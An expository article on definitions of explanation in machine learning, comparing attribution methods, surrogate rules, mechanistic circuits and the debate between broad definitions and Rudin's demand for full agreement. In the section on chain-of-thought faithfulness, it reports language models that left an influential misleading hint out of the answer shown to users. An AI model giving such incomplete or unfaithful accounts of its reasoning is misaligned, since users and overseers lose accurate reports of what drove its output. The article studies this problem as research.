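# What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning model, and when a partial one is reliable

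## Models, their decision rules, and the kinds of explanation on offer

In machine learning, an explanation is, roughly, information that helps a person understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Models need explaining because engineers write a training procedure rather than rules for granting loans or reading X-rays. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers (the model's parameters) until the outputs fit a body of examples. In older systems, people wrote the rules themselves, so MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis.

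Researchers use the word "explanation" for heat maps, if-then rules, lists of influential training cases, diagrams of a network's inner parts and, more recently, the commentary that language models write about their own answers. They disagree about whether all of these deserve the name, and much of the disagreement concerns accounts that leave out most of the model.

### Why the rules are implicit

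Suppose a bank's model receives three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether there is a guarantor (G), whether income is high (I) and whether debt is low (D). After training, it approves an application if G or (I and D). There are eight possible inputs, and the model approves five of them. These are the four with a guarantor and the one with no guarantor but high income and low debt.

The loan model can follow that rule even if nobody at the bank wrote it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the term "implicit decision rules" for the regularities that take any classifier from input to output, whether or not anyone can state them. Anyone can state the loan model's rule after trying eight inputs, but that approach quickly fails as models grow. ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic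 operations on a single image, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*. An engineer can print all those numbers and still not know which features of an image the network responds to. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do.

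A good test score doesn't show which rule a model has learned, because different rules can produce the same score. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels always shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels always had different colours; in the other, neither was true. A network could classify the images perfectly by checking either the corners or the top-middle pixels. It learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training, and switched to the other rule only when they penalised it for being sensitive to the corners.

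The same ambiguity can be dangerous in a hospital. Ross and colleagues retell the case of a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of *lower* risk. Asthma patients had done well in the training data because hospitals had given them better care.

### What there is to explain

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. If a fire explains why there is smoke, the smoke is the explanandum and the fire is the explanans. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, applies these terms to an image classifier. The network's classification of a picture is the explanandum, and a heat map over the picture is the explanans. The review reserves the word "explanation" for the algorithm that produces the heat map, while most other authors use it for the heat map itself.

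A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why the model turned down a particular applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which applicants get loans in general. Neither has to describe the model's internal computation, which can be explained separately. For example, two programs could implement the loan rule in different ways. One checks for a guarantor and, if there is none, checks income and debt. The other looks each applicant up in a table of the five approved combinations. They make the same decisions on all eight inputs, but a description of the steps inside one is false of the other. Gilpin and colleagues divide explanations of the internals into accounts of processing, which are comparable to a trace of a program as it runs, and accounts of representation, which are comparable to a description of its data structures.

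*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes a model's prediction from the real-world quantity it predicts. Explanations of the two are easy to confuse. A correct explanation of why a bank's model expects an applicant to default may be a poor explanation of why borrowers default. Similarly, asthma did lower the risk predicted by the pneumonia model, but that fact was a terrible guide to treating patients.

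### The families of methods

Most methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the main families of these methods. They also classified 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with the help of a language model, and found that 31 per cent dealt with concept-based methods and 18 per cent with feature attribution. But of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered their survey, 70.6 per cent reported using feature attribution, in sixteen distinct versions.

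A feature attribution gives each input feature a score that is meant to measure how much the feature mattered to a prediction. If the output varies smoothly with the input, the input gradient provides such scores with little computation. It is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input number xᵢ, and a large slope means that the prediction is sensitive to that pixel or word. Ross and colleagues concede that the slopes can be too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes. The loan model as described has no gradient, because its output is either yes or no and can't vary smoothly.

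Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which works without access to the model's insides, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original only near one input. The procedure removes random words from a document (or greys out random patches of an image) and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The goal is to find the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the weights fell on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have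 nothing to do with either subject.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds the requirement that the feature scores sum to the model's output minus a base value. This is called the summation property, and it can be written f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where the base value φ₀ is the output expected when no features are known. Each score φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. If the eight loan inputs are equally common, the base value is 5/8 and the scores of any approved applicant must add up to 3/8. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive division meets this requirement and two others. The proof assumes some way of assigning the model an output when part of the input is missing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*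 (2026) stresses that this choice has consequences of its own.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, instead of giving scores. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people contest a decision or get a better one next time, which doesn't require an account of the algorithm's logic. One decision can have several counterfactuals. In the loan model, an applicant whose only strength is low debt could get approval by finding a guarantor or by earning more.

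Example-based explanations point to data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) traces a prediction back through the learning algorithm to the training examples most responsible for it. The bank would get a list of the past applicants whose records most influenced today's decision. The list can expose a mislabelled record, but the reader still has to work out what the cases have in common.

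Pixels and single words are often the wrong units for answering a person's question about a model, so concept-based methods try to use better ones. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, in which an analyst supplies examples of a concept, finds a corresponding direction in the network's internal state, and tests how that direction affects the predictions. Sparse autoencoders don't require the analyst to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that takes the activations of one layer of a language model (the numbers the layer computes for a given text) and converts them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then reconstructs the activations from that list as closely as it can. Researchers can interpret each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language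 Models* (2026) describes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that these entries were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

A list of concepts doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) defines as subgraphs of the network that implement algorithms a human can understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the output "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model produced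 "Sacramento". This is a mechanistic explanation, one that identifies a model's internal parts and how they cause its output.

Language models offer another source of explanation in their stated reasoning, the text they write about how they reached an answer, including the "chain of thought" that precedes it. Because this is the easiest explanation to read, readers need to distinguish its plausibility from its faithfulness, meaning its agreement with what the model did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answers of twelve openly available models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary thinking text but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither.

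### Models readable by design

All of these methods describe the model through a separate object, such as a set of scores or a diagram, which can misrepresent it. A model that is readable by design needs no such object, because its decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. Sharkey and colleagues give decision trees, linear models and generalized additive models (sums of one curve per feature) as standard examples. The written formula "G or (I and D)" is also readable by design, but a neural network that has learned to make the same eight decisions is not.

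A model's type does not guarantee that people can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no user can understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even by inspecting every weight. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where they are feasible, but no one knows how to build a large language model that way, so post hoc methods are often the only option for those systems.

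### Reliability and coverage

Suppose the bank describes its loan model with either a narrow statement, "a guarantor is enough for approval", or a sweeping one, "the model approves if and only if there is a guarantor".

| Guarantor | High income | Low debt | Model's decision | "A guarantor suffices" | "If and only if there is a guarantor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | right | right |
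| yes | yes | no | approve | right | right |
| yes | no | yes | approve | right | right |
| yes | no | no | approve | right | right |
| no | yes | yes | approve | no claim | wrong |
| no | yes | no | reject | no claim | right |
| no | no | yes | reject | no claim | right |
| no | no | no | reject | no claim | right |

Coverage is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation addresses, and reliability is how often the explanation is true within that scope. An explanation with less than full coverage is partial. The narrow statement is partial but perfectly reliable, since it covers four of the eight inputs and is right on all four. The sweeping statement covers all eight but is wrong on one.

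The sweeping statement is right for seven of the eight inputs, but those inputs may not be equally common among the bank's real applicants. If 30 per cent of applicants have no guarantor, a high income and low debt, the statement is wrong about all of that 30 per cent. The narrow statement is right about everyone it covers, whatever the mix of applicants, though the mix affects how many people it covers.

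Because the narrow statement leaves out income, a reader may conclude that income never matters. It doesn't matter for applicants with a guarantor, but it decides the case for those with low debt and no guarantor. A reader who draws this conclusion has in effect added "and nothing else does" to "a guarantor suffices", which produces the sweeping statement. The mistake is in this addition, so the narrow statement is still true.

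How easily people can tell where an explanation applies depends partly on its form. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) compared LIME's weights with if-then rules that they called anchors. An anchor for a model that predicts incomes might be "if the person has no education beyond high school, the prediction is almost always $50,000 or less." The condition shows which people the rule covers. LIME weights also have a limited scope, but they don't show where it ends, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin thought could lead people into error. They defined coverage as how often someone thinks they can predict the model's output, and precision (their word for reliability) as how often those predictions are correct. Precision in this sense is close to simulatability, the ability of someone who has the explanation to predict the model's output on new inputs. *MAnchors* (2025)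 instead defines both terms for the rule itself, with coverage as the size of the region where the rule applies and precision as the share of inputs there that get the same prediction.

It is easy to make an explanation reliable if it covers very few inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule so specific that only one input meets it will be perfectly precise but useless. "A person with a guarantor, a low income and high debt gets the loan" is a rule of that kind. Partial explanations can cover much more, at least in favourable conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models built from 400 decision trees each. With precision set to be around 95 per cent, a pair of short rules covered 65 per cent of the inputs in a dataset about incomes and 81 per cent in one about hospital readmissions. They point out that these conditions suited their method, since the models behaved simply over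 much of the input space. Lindsey and colleagues, working on a language model, reported far lower coverage. Their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

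## The view that any reliable information about decision rules is an explanation

Ross and colleagues (2017) defined an explanation as something that "provides reliable information about the model's implicit decision rules for a given prediction". Anchors and the diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku both meet this definition if they are true of the model they describe, even though they leave out much of it. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross's 2018 master's thesis built around the same work, repeats the definition unchanged. The definition is easy to satisfy, mostly because of the conditions it omits.

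### What the wording asks for

The word "reliable" excludes the most, but Ross and colleagues don't say how reliable an explanation has to be. The narrow statement about the loan model, that a guarantor is enough for approval, clearly explains why an applicant with a guarantor got the loan. It is less clear whether the sweeping statement, that the model approves if and only if there is a guarantor, counts as an explanation. For an applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor, it correctly predicts rejection, but it also falsely implies that paying off the debt wouldn't help her. The wording of the view doesn't settle whether one false implication disqualifies the statement.

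"Information" can take any form, including a heat map or a sentence, and there is no minimum amount. The phrase "about the model's implicit decision rules" is more restrictive, since it excludes even a true account of why borrowers default. But decision rules relate inputs to outputs, so an explanation can leave out the model's internal parts entirely.

The phrase "for a given prediction" limits the definition to local explanations. But the thesis also counts some descriptions of whole models as explanations, so the limit probably reflects the method the paper introduced, which works on one input at a time.

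Read literally, the definition allows for a reliable explanation that no human could follow. Ross and colleagues reserve the word "interpretable" for models that provide explanations in a form humans can understand. The definition also doesn't require an explanation to serve a purpose or reflect well on the model. Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" only if its rules generalise well and agree with what experts know. The pneumonia model failed that test because of its asthma rule, and a good explanation of the model would have to report that rule.

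### The input gradient as an explanation

This loose definition suited Ross and colleagues, who wanted to correct the reasons behind a network's predictions while training it. They had to explain every training example many times, so speed mattered more than readability. On one of their image datasets, each explanation took 1.54 seconds on a laptop with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with the input gradient.

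Suppose a smoother loan model uses only income, in thousands of pounds, and gives a probability of approval p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (income − 30)/2. Its decision boundary, where refusal turns into approval, is at £30,000. The slope there is 0.125 per £1,000, so the gradient predicts that an extra £1,000 will raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.625. The true figure is 0.622. For an extra £10,000 from the same starting point, the gradient predicts an impossible probability of 1.75.

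The gradient is a first-order description of the model, meaning that f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ when the change δ in the input x is small. With many features, the decision boundary is a surface, and the gradient at any point on it is perpendicular to the surface.

The slopes can be misleading far from the boundary. In the example, the slope at an income of £50,000 is about 0.00002, although income is the only thing the model uses. The slope is correct, since a slightly different income would barely change the model's output for that applicant. But it would be wrong to infer that income played no part in the applicant's approval.

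### Training a network to be right for the right reasons

To use gradients in training, someone who knows the data marks the features that ought to be irrelevant. The mark A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then looks for parameters θ that make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

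Here ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ross and colleagues call the first term "right answers", because it grows when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They call the term with λ₁ "right reasons". It adds up the squared slopes at the marked features, so the loss increases when the network is sensitive to features it should ignore. The last term keeps the parameters small.

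*Right for the Right Reasons* recommends raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are of similar size. If λ₁ is much too large, the network no longer learns the right answers and does no better than chance. The method shrinks the slopes of irrelevant features rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small slope far from the boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be.

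All their experiments used a small network with two hidden layers. On the toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images, the network always learned the corner rule without intervention. To make it switch to the top-middle rule, they had to mark the corners in roughly 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the dataset. Fifty images were enough if marked examples appeared in every batch of training data. At intermediate settings, the network learned a hybrid of the two rules.

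On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network reached 96 per cent accuracy on test images. For Decoy MNIST, a harder test, the researchers added a small grey patch to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network then scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant and retrained the network, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without patches.

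They also built the Iris-Cancer dataset by joining flower measurements to breast-cancer records, so that the species of flower revealed the diagnosis. It had 100 examples with 34 features each, four of them from the flowers. Across 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92 per cent accuracy, which fell to 81 per cent when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on the flower features, it did almost equally well with and without them.

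These repairs required someone to know which features were suspect. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed training a network, marking the features with the largest slopes, and training another network with a penalty on those. On the toy images, this procedure found the top-middle rule in its second round. The third network performed at chance, as it should have, because no other rule was left to find. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy was already back to normal with the second network, although nobody had identified the patches beforehand. In later rounds, however, some networks went back to using the patches, and on newsgroup posts the test accuracy was unstable.

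### What the experiments prove

The design of Decoy MNIST makes the inference fairly strong. The test patches were random, so a network that relied on them had to make mistakes. Suppressing the slopes at the patches removed those mistakes, which would be hard to explain if the slopes had nothing to do with the network's rule. Ross concluded that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions".

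The loss penalises slopes of the summed log probabilities, but the heat maps in the paper mostly show slopes of the probability itself, and the two can differ greatly. In the income example at £50,000, the penalised slope is about −0.5 and the displayed one is 0.00002. A successful penalty is therefore not direct evidence that the heat maps are reliable. The experiment without annotations provides better evidence, because it used the slopes of the probability to decide what to penalise, and on Decoy MNIST that was enough to steer the next network away from the patches.

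A small slope is weaker evidence than a large one, because it may mean that the network doesn't use a feature or only that the input is far from the boundary. Ross reports a toy problem in which the penalty greatly outweighed the "right answers" term. Training then began to set the slopes to zero in certain areas, usually near the edges of the data. Low slopes produced this way don't show that a feature has stopped mattering.

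None of these results shows that a person who reads a gradient will draw true conclusions from it. The training procedure used the gradients as numbers and didn't have to interpret them. Ross and colleagues say that both gradients and LIME let users detect the decoy patches, but they ran no study with users. They present one image, of a 7 that the patch led the network to classify as a 3. With random patches the network still got 55 per cent of the digits right, when guessing would get about 10 per cent, so it doesn't ignore the handwriting. Someone looking at the bright corner on that image's heat map might well conclude that it does.

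The authors admit that gradients are hard to read when single features, such as pixels, mean little to people. Computer vision researchers often smooth the gradients to make them clearer. Ross objects that smoothing may hide a model's real sensitivity to background pixels, making the picture easier to read but less reliable. A definition that separates reliability from readability at least makes this tradeoff visible.

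The networks were also very small. In the decoy experiments, the researchers had planted the false clues themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. Ross considers this knowledge a strength and recommends it to anyone who evaluates explanations, because without some independent knowledge of the right answer, "we may end up rationalizing our predictions rather than explaining them".

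### How far the word stretches

Ross counts many things besides gradients as explanations, including a decision tree fitted to imitate a network. An accurate tree may have to be too deep for anyone to follow, so Ross describes work that trains the network itself to be easy for a shallow tree to imitate. Ross also counts a list of similar cases. People find this kind of explanation natural, but it can confuse them if the network measures similarity differently than they do.

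Ross also wants explanations in terms of concepts, because the level at which someone describes a decision affects how useful the description is. In an example borrowed from the psychologist Frank Keil, someone asks why John took the train to New York. "He had tickets for a Broadway show" is a good answer. The answer that he moved his right foot from the platform to the train is accurate but poor, though it still counts as an explanation in this usage.

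In a small experiment, Ross applied the idea to training images in which small white squares appeared on dark backgrounds and large ones on light backgrounds, so either size or background was enough to identify the class. An ordinary network used both clues and scored about 75 per cent on each of two test sets, one where only size still predicted the class and one where only background did. Ross then trained a pair of networks on a representation that separated size from background, with a penalty if their slopes were similar. Each network was nearly perfect on one test set and at chance on the other, so the two had learned different rules. The method probably would not have worked using slopes with respect to individual pixels, because every pixel carries some information about both clues.

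Adversarial images, which an attacker alters until a network's answer changes, are surprising candidates for explanations. For an ordinary network, the alterations tend to look like noise. Ross found that when networks were trained so that their outputs changed slowly as the input changed, the altered images began to resemble the digit the attacker was aiming for, and wrote that such images "become explanations". They seem to show the features the network associates with that digit.

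A pilot study with 11 people gave this some support. Participants chose the label they found most plausible for each altered image. For handwritten digits, they chose the attacker's target for 16.4 per cent of the images made against the small-slope network and 2.0 per cent of those made against an ordinary one. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. Ross says that a larger and more rigorous study is needed. Even a larger study of this kind would show only what the images look like to people, not whether people who have seen them can predict what the network will do next.

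An altered image also has to be turned into a claim, such as "lengthening this stroke makes the network more likely to answer 7", before anyone can judge whether it is reliable. The image by itself is neither true nor false. The same goes for heat maps and lists of similar cases. Much of the definition's breadth depends on this unstated step, and two people may draw different claims from the same picture.

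### Other broad definitions

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not even require an explanation to be reliable. It defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, and calls this definition deliberately broad. The definition covers documentation about how a system was built, and a siren can also qualify if people can learn something about the system's status from its pitch.

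The NIST explanation principle requires only that a system supply something of this kind. Separate principles require that the intended audience can understand it, that it correctly reflects how the system works, and that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for. The main difference from Ross and colleagues' 2017 definition concerns false accounts. If a language model gives a fluent but untrue account of how it reached an answer, that account is an inaccurate explanation under the NIST definition, but under the 2017 definition it is not an explanation at all. This difference could matter outside research, because under the NIST definition a bank could satisfy a rule that required only "an explanation" by giving a false one.

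Phillips and colleagues also defend brief explanations. The alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives a two-word reason for taking cover. They say that by some measures it may not count as highly accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but they consider its brevity appropriate in an emergency. The alert is true, and its only possible fault is that it leaves things out. Using "accuracy" to mean both truth and completeness makes a short true statement look partly false.

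In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as any tool that helps people understand part of how a model or algorithm works. It need not capture the full behaviour, as long as it communicates important insights. They accept partial explanations because some problems need complex models, and a complex model that fits its data well may not have learned any simple rules that someone could write down. They also report the concern that an approximation can distort the original model's logic. Like the 2017 definition, theirs allows partial coverage, but the explanation must help people understand, so a gradient used only by a training procedure would not qualify.

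In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take a broad view of explanation, arguing that neural networks are already explainable under four established philosophical accounts of scientific explanation. The oldest of these is the deductive-nomological account, on which explaining something means deducing it from premises that include at least one law. For example, the movement of a steel ball on a table can be deduced from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close.

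Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of breast tissue. They say a classification can be explained by listing every weight in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, because the classification follows from these by deduction. They argue that networks also fit the other three accounts, in which an explanation cites statistical laws, causal processes, or a mechanism's parts and activities.

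Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity can make an explanation harder to understand without making it any less an explanation, because the deduction is still valid. This is their reply to the obvious objection that a list of millions of weights explains nothing to anyone. They do require explanations to be true. Adding irrelevant remarks about "hexed salt" to an explanation of why salt dissolves only makes it a worse explanation, but if the law is replaced with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", it no longer explains, because the new law is false.

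They also point out that, on most current philosophical accounts, understanding something requires having an explanation of it. But a person can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do when they first learn one. This answers critics who infer from a lack of understanding that there is no explanation. They concede that their position is contentious, and it won't persuade those who define explanation by its effect on an audience. An engineer who has printed out all the weights and still has no idea why the network flagged a scan may feel that calling the weights an explanation doesn't solve the problem.

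Erasmus and colleagues use a new name, interpretation, for turning an explanation into a more understandable one. They illustrate one way of doing this with a network that has learned the absolute value function, h(x) = |x|. The simpler description f(x) = x is perfectly reliable for positive inputs, which make up half the number line.

Ross and colleagues' view differs from the 2017 view in more than strictness. On the deductive account, the premises must entail the output. An input gradient describes only how the output would change, so it doesn't entail anything about the output's level. Ross and colleagues therefore accept some explanations that wouldn't qualify under the deductive account, although they might qualify under one of the other three.

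### The case for breadth

The best argument for a broad definition is the repair of the Decoy MNIST network, which was sensitive to the corner patch. That fact leaves out nearly everything the network does with a handwritten digit and identifies no internal cause, and nobody had to understand it for the repair to work. Still, acting on it restored test accuracy from 55 per cent to normal. A definition that excluded this fact would rule out information that served one of the main purposes for which people want explanations.

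A broad definition also distinguishes between different kinds of failure. A complete list of weights is true but unreadable, a fluent account can be false, and "a guarantor is enough" is true and readable but covers only some applicants. If an explanation had to be true and readable and cover every case, none of these would qualify, and nobody would know from the label "not an explanation" what to fix.

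This view counts even trivial truths as explanations, since a statement like "Income sometimes affects the decision" is reliable information about the loan model. Critics charge that a definition this general can't be used to test or compare methods. Defenders can answer that a trivial explanation is a poor one, like Keil's answer about the foot, and that telling good explanations from poor ones is a separate task from deciding what counts as an explanation.

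Under a stricter definition that required an explanation to describe everything a model does, nobody could claim to have explained a large language model, and a diagram that accurately describes a small part of its behaviour would be no more of an explanation than a made-up story. Ross and colleagues' definition excludes the story but counts the diagram as an explanation with low coverage.

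## The view that an explanation must agree with the model everywhere

The 2017 definition sets no minimum on how much of a model an explanation has to match. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that anything short of a full match is dangerous when a model influences decisions about parole, bail or medical treatment. She was writing about black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

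### Why a simpler model must be wrong somewhere

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanatory model matched the black box perfectly, a hospital could use it instead, since it would make the same decisions and people could read it. If the hospital still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

The user usually can't tell where an explanation disagrees with the model. Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. Since nobody knows which tenth, she concludes that users can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

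That conclusion is somewhat hasty. A faulty explanation of a model isn't evidence that the model decides badly, and a developer who is only looking for bugs might accept an explanation that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Rudin doubts that such an explanation helps even the developer, who then has to troubleshoot two models, the original and the explanation.

Rudin advises using models that are readable by design. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the team found it easier to correct problems in the data because they could read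 the models. Where a readable model does as well as the black box, there seems little reason to use a surrogate. But most of her evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, like age or number of arrests. For images, where deep networks have a large advantage, she claims only that researchers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors, builds Rudin's argument into its definitions. They say that a model was never really a black box if a second model is completely faithful to it, so any explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They add that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the original model's decision boundary. These are the less obvious cases, where people would most want an explanation.

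They also claim to find a paradox. Call the black box M₁ and the explanation M₂. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, both are readable and the explanation is unnecessary. If it doesn't, the relation between the two models is opaque, and explaining it requires a third model, M₃. The same two possibilities then apply to M₃, and so on without end.

This argument isn't convincing. A bank that found a readable formula matching its network on every input would have succeeded, even if it then stopped using the network. Nobody needs M₃ to find out how M₂ relates to M₁, because anyone with access to both can run them on the same inputs and count the disagreements. The count won't show where every error is, but that is Rudin's original problem, and it doesn't lead to a regress.

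Afroogh and colleagues would have experts verify and certify the outputs of black boxes instead of explaining the models to users. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison has a weakness, because the pneumonia model's association of asthma with lower risk fitted the hospital records very well, and a check against similar records would have passed it.

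### The trade-off between readable and full descriptions

Gilpin and colleagues drew a less drastic conclusion from the same difficulty. They judge an explanation by both its interpretability and its "completeness". An interpretable explanation is simple enough for a person to understand and uses words that mean something to that person. A more "complete" explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, so the term combines coverage with reliability. A printout of a network's parameters and operations is perfectly "complete" but unreadable. DeepRED, which converts a deep network into a decision tree, has a milder form of this problem because its trees are closely faithful to the network but can be very large.

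The loan model, which approves an applicant if there is a guarantor or if income is high and debt is low, illustrates the trade-off. The best rule that uses none of these three facts is "approve everyone", which matches the model on five of the eight possible inputs. The best rule that uses one fact is "approve only applicants with a guarantor", which matches on seven. Adding a second fact doesn't improve the match, and a rule needs all three facts to match on all eight inputs.

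Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method along this whole curve instead of at one point, and they want systems to offer more detailed descriptions to people willing to read them. One reason is that people are biased towards simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on human judges may build systems that are persuasive rather than transparent. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

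Gilpin and colleagues call it fundamentally unethical to simplify a description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. They consider it worse if someone has optimised the description to hide a system's undesirable attributes. Their objection is narrower than Rudin's because it allows a simple description whose limitations the user understands.

### Testing the argument on the loan model

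The rule "the model approves if and only if there is a guarantor" is the kind of surrogate Rudin has in mind, because it gives a prediction for every input. Her argument succeeds against it, because the loan model depends on all three facts and any rule that uses fewer must be wrong on at least one input. This rule is wrong on one of the eight, and a customer who had only the surrogate couldn't tell which.

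The bank can't solve the problem by publishing a full list of the surrogate's mistakes, at least for a complicated model. When the output is yes or no, a reader could reproduce the whole model by using the surrogate and reversing its prediction for everything on the list. So if the model is too complicated to write down readably, the list is too.

But the argument fails for the narrow statement that a guarantor is enough for approval. That statement is simpler than the model and isn't equivalent to it, yet it is never wrong. An explanation can differ from the model by making no claim about some inputs, but Rudin assumes that any explanation that isn't identical to the model must disagree with it somewhere.

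The same distinction applies to her figure of 90 per cent. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90 per cent of inputs and nobody knows which, every one of its explanations is in some doubt. But everyone covered by a rule can rely on its explanation if the rule applies to 90 per cent of inputs, makes no claim about the others and is right wherever it applies.

Rules like that are hard to find for large models. Anyone can check the narrow statement on its four inputs, but for a network with thousands of input features, someone has to either prove that the rule holds, which is possible in some cases, or test it on a sample. Testing on a sample brings back part of Rudin's worry, because an anchor that matches the model on 95 per cent of the inputs it covers is wrong about the other 5 per cent, and the user can't tell which those are.

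Unlike an anchor, a set of LIME weights doesn't specify where its scope ends. A reader who applies the weights to a very different applicant is using them as a surrogate for every input, and Rudin's argument then applies in full. So users of a partial explanation need to know where its scope ends, even if the explanation is true of everything inside it.

Rudin also criticizes explanations that are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Her example is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered to a network. She shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may be right about which pixels mattered, but a map that would do equally well for a flute can't explain why the network classified the picture as a dog. Readers can't see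 this problem when a paper prints only the map for the correct label. The narrow statement about guarantors doesn't have this problem, since it implies approval and excludes refusal. On the broad definition, the husky map would still be an explanation, though a poor one.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a milder position than Rudin. It accepts that post hoc methods can succeed in principle, but points out that standard training optimises a model only for prediction, so nothing guarantees that they will. It also argues that even faithful post hoc explanations can be arbitrary. The loan model shows one way this could happen. If an applicant has a guarantor, a high income and low debt, the guarantor alone was enough for approval, and so were the income and debt together. If the bank mentions only one of these reasons, nothing in the model determines which one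 it should choose.

### The rationalization objection

Some critics would object even to a surrogate that matched nearly all of the model's predictions, because it might reach them in a different way. According to Rudin, most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so a surrogate that used race could imitate such a model fairly well. Its explanation for a high score would then be that the person is black, even though the model didn't use race.

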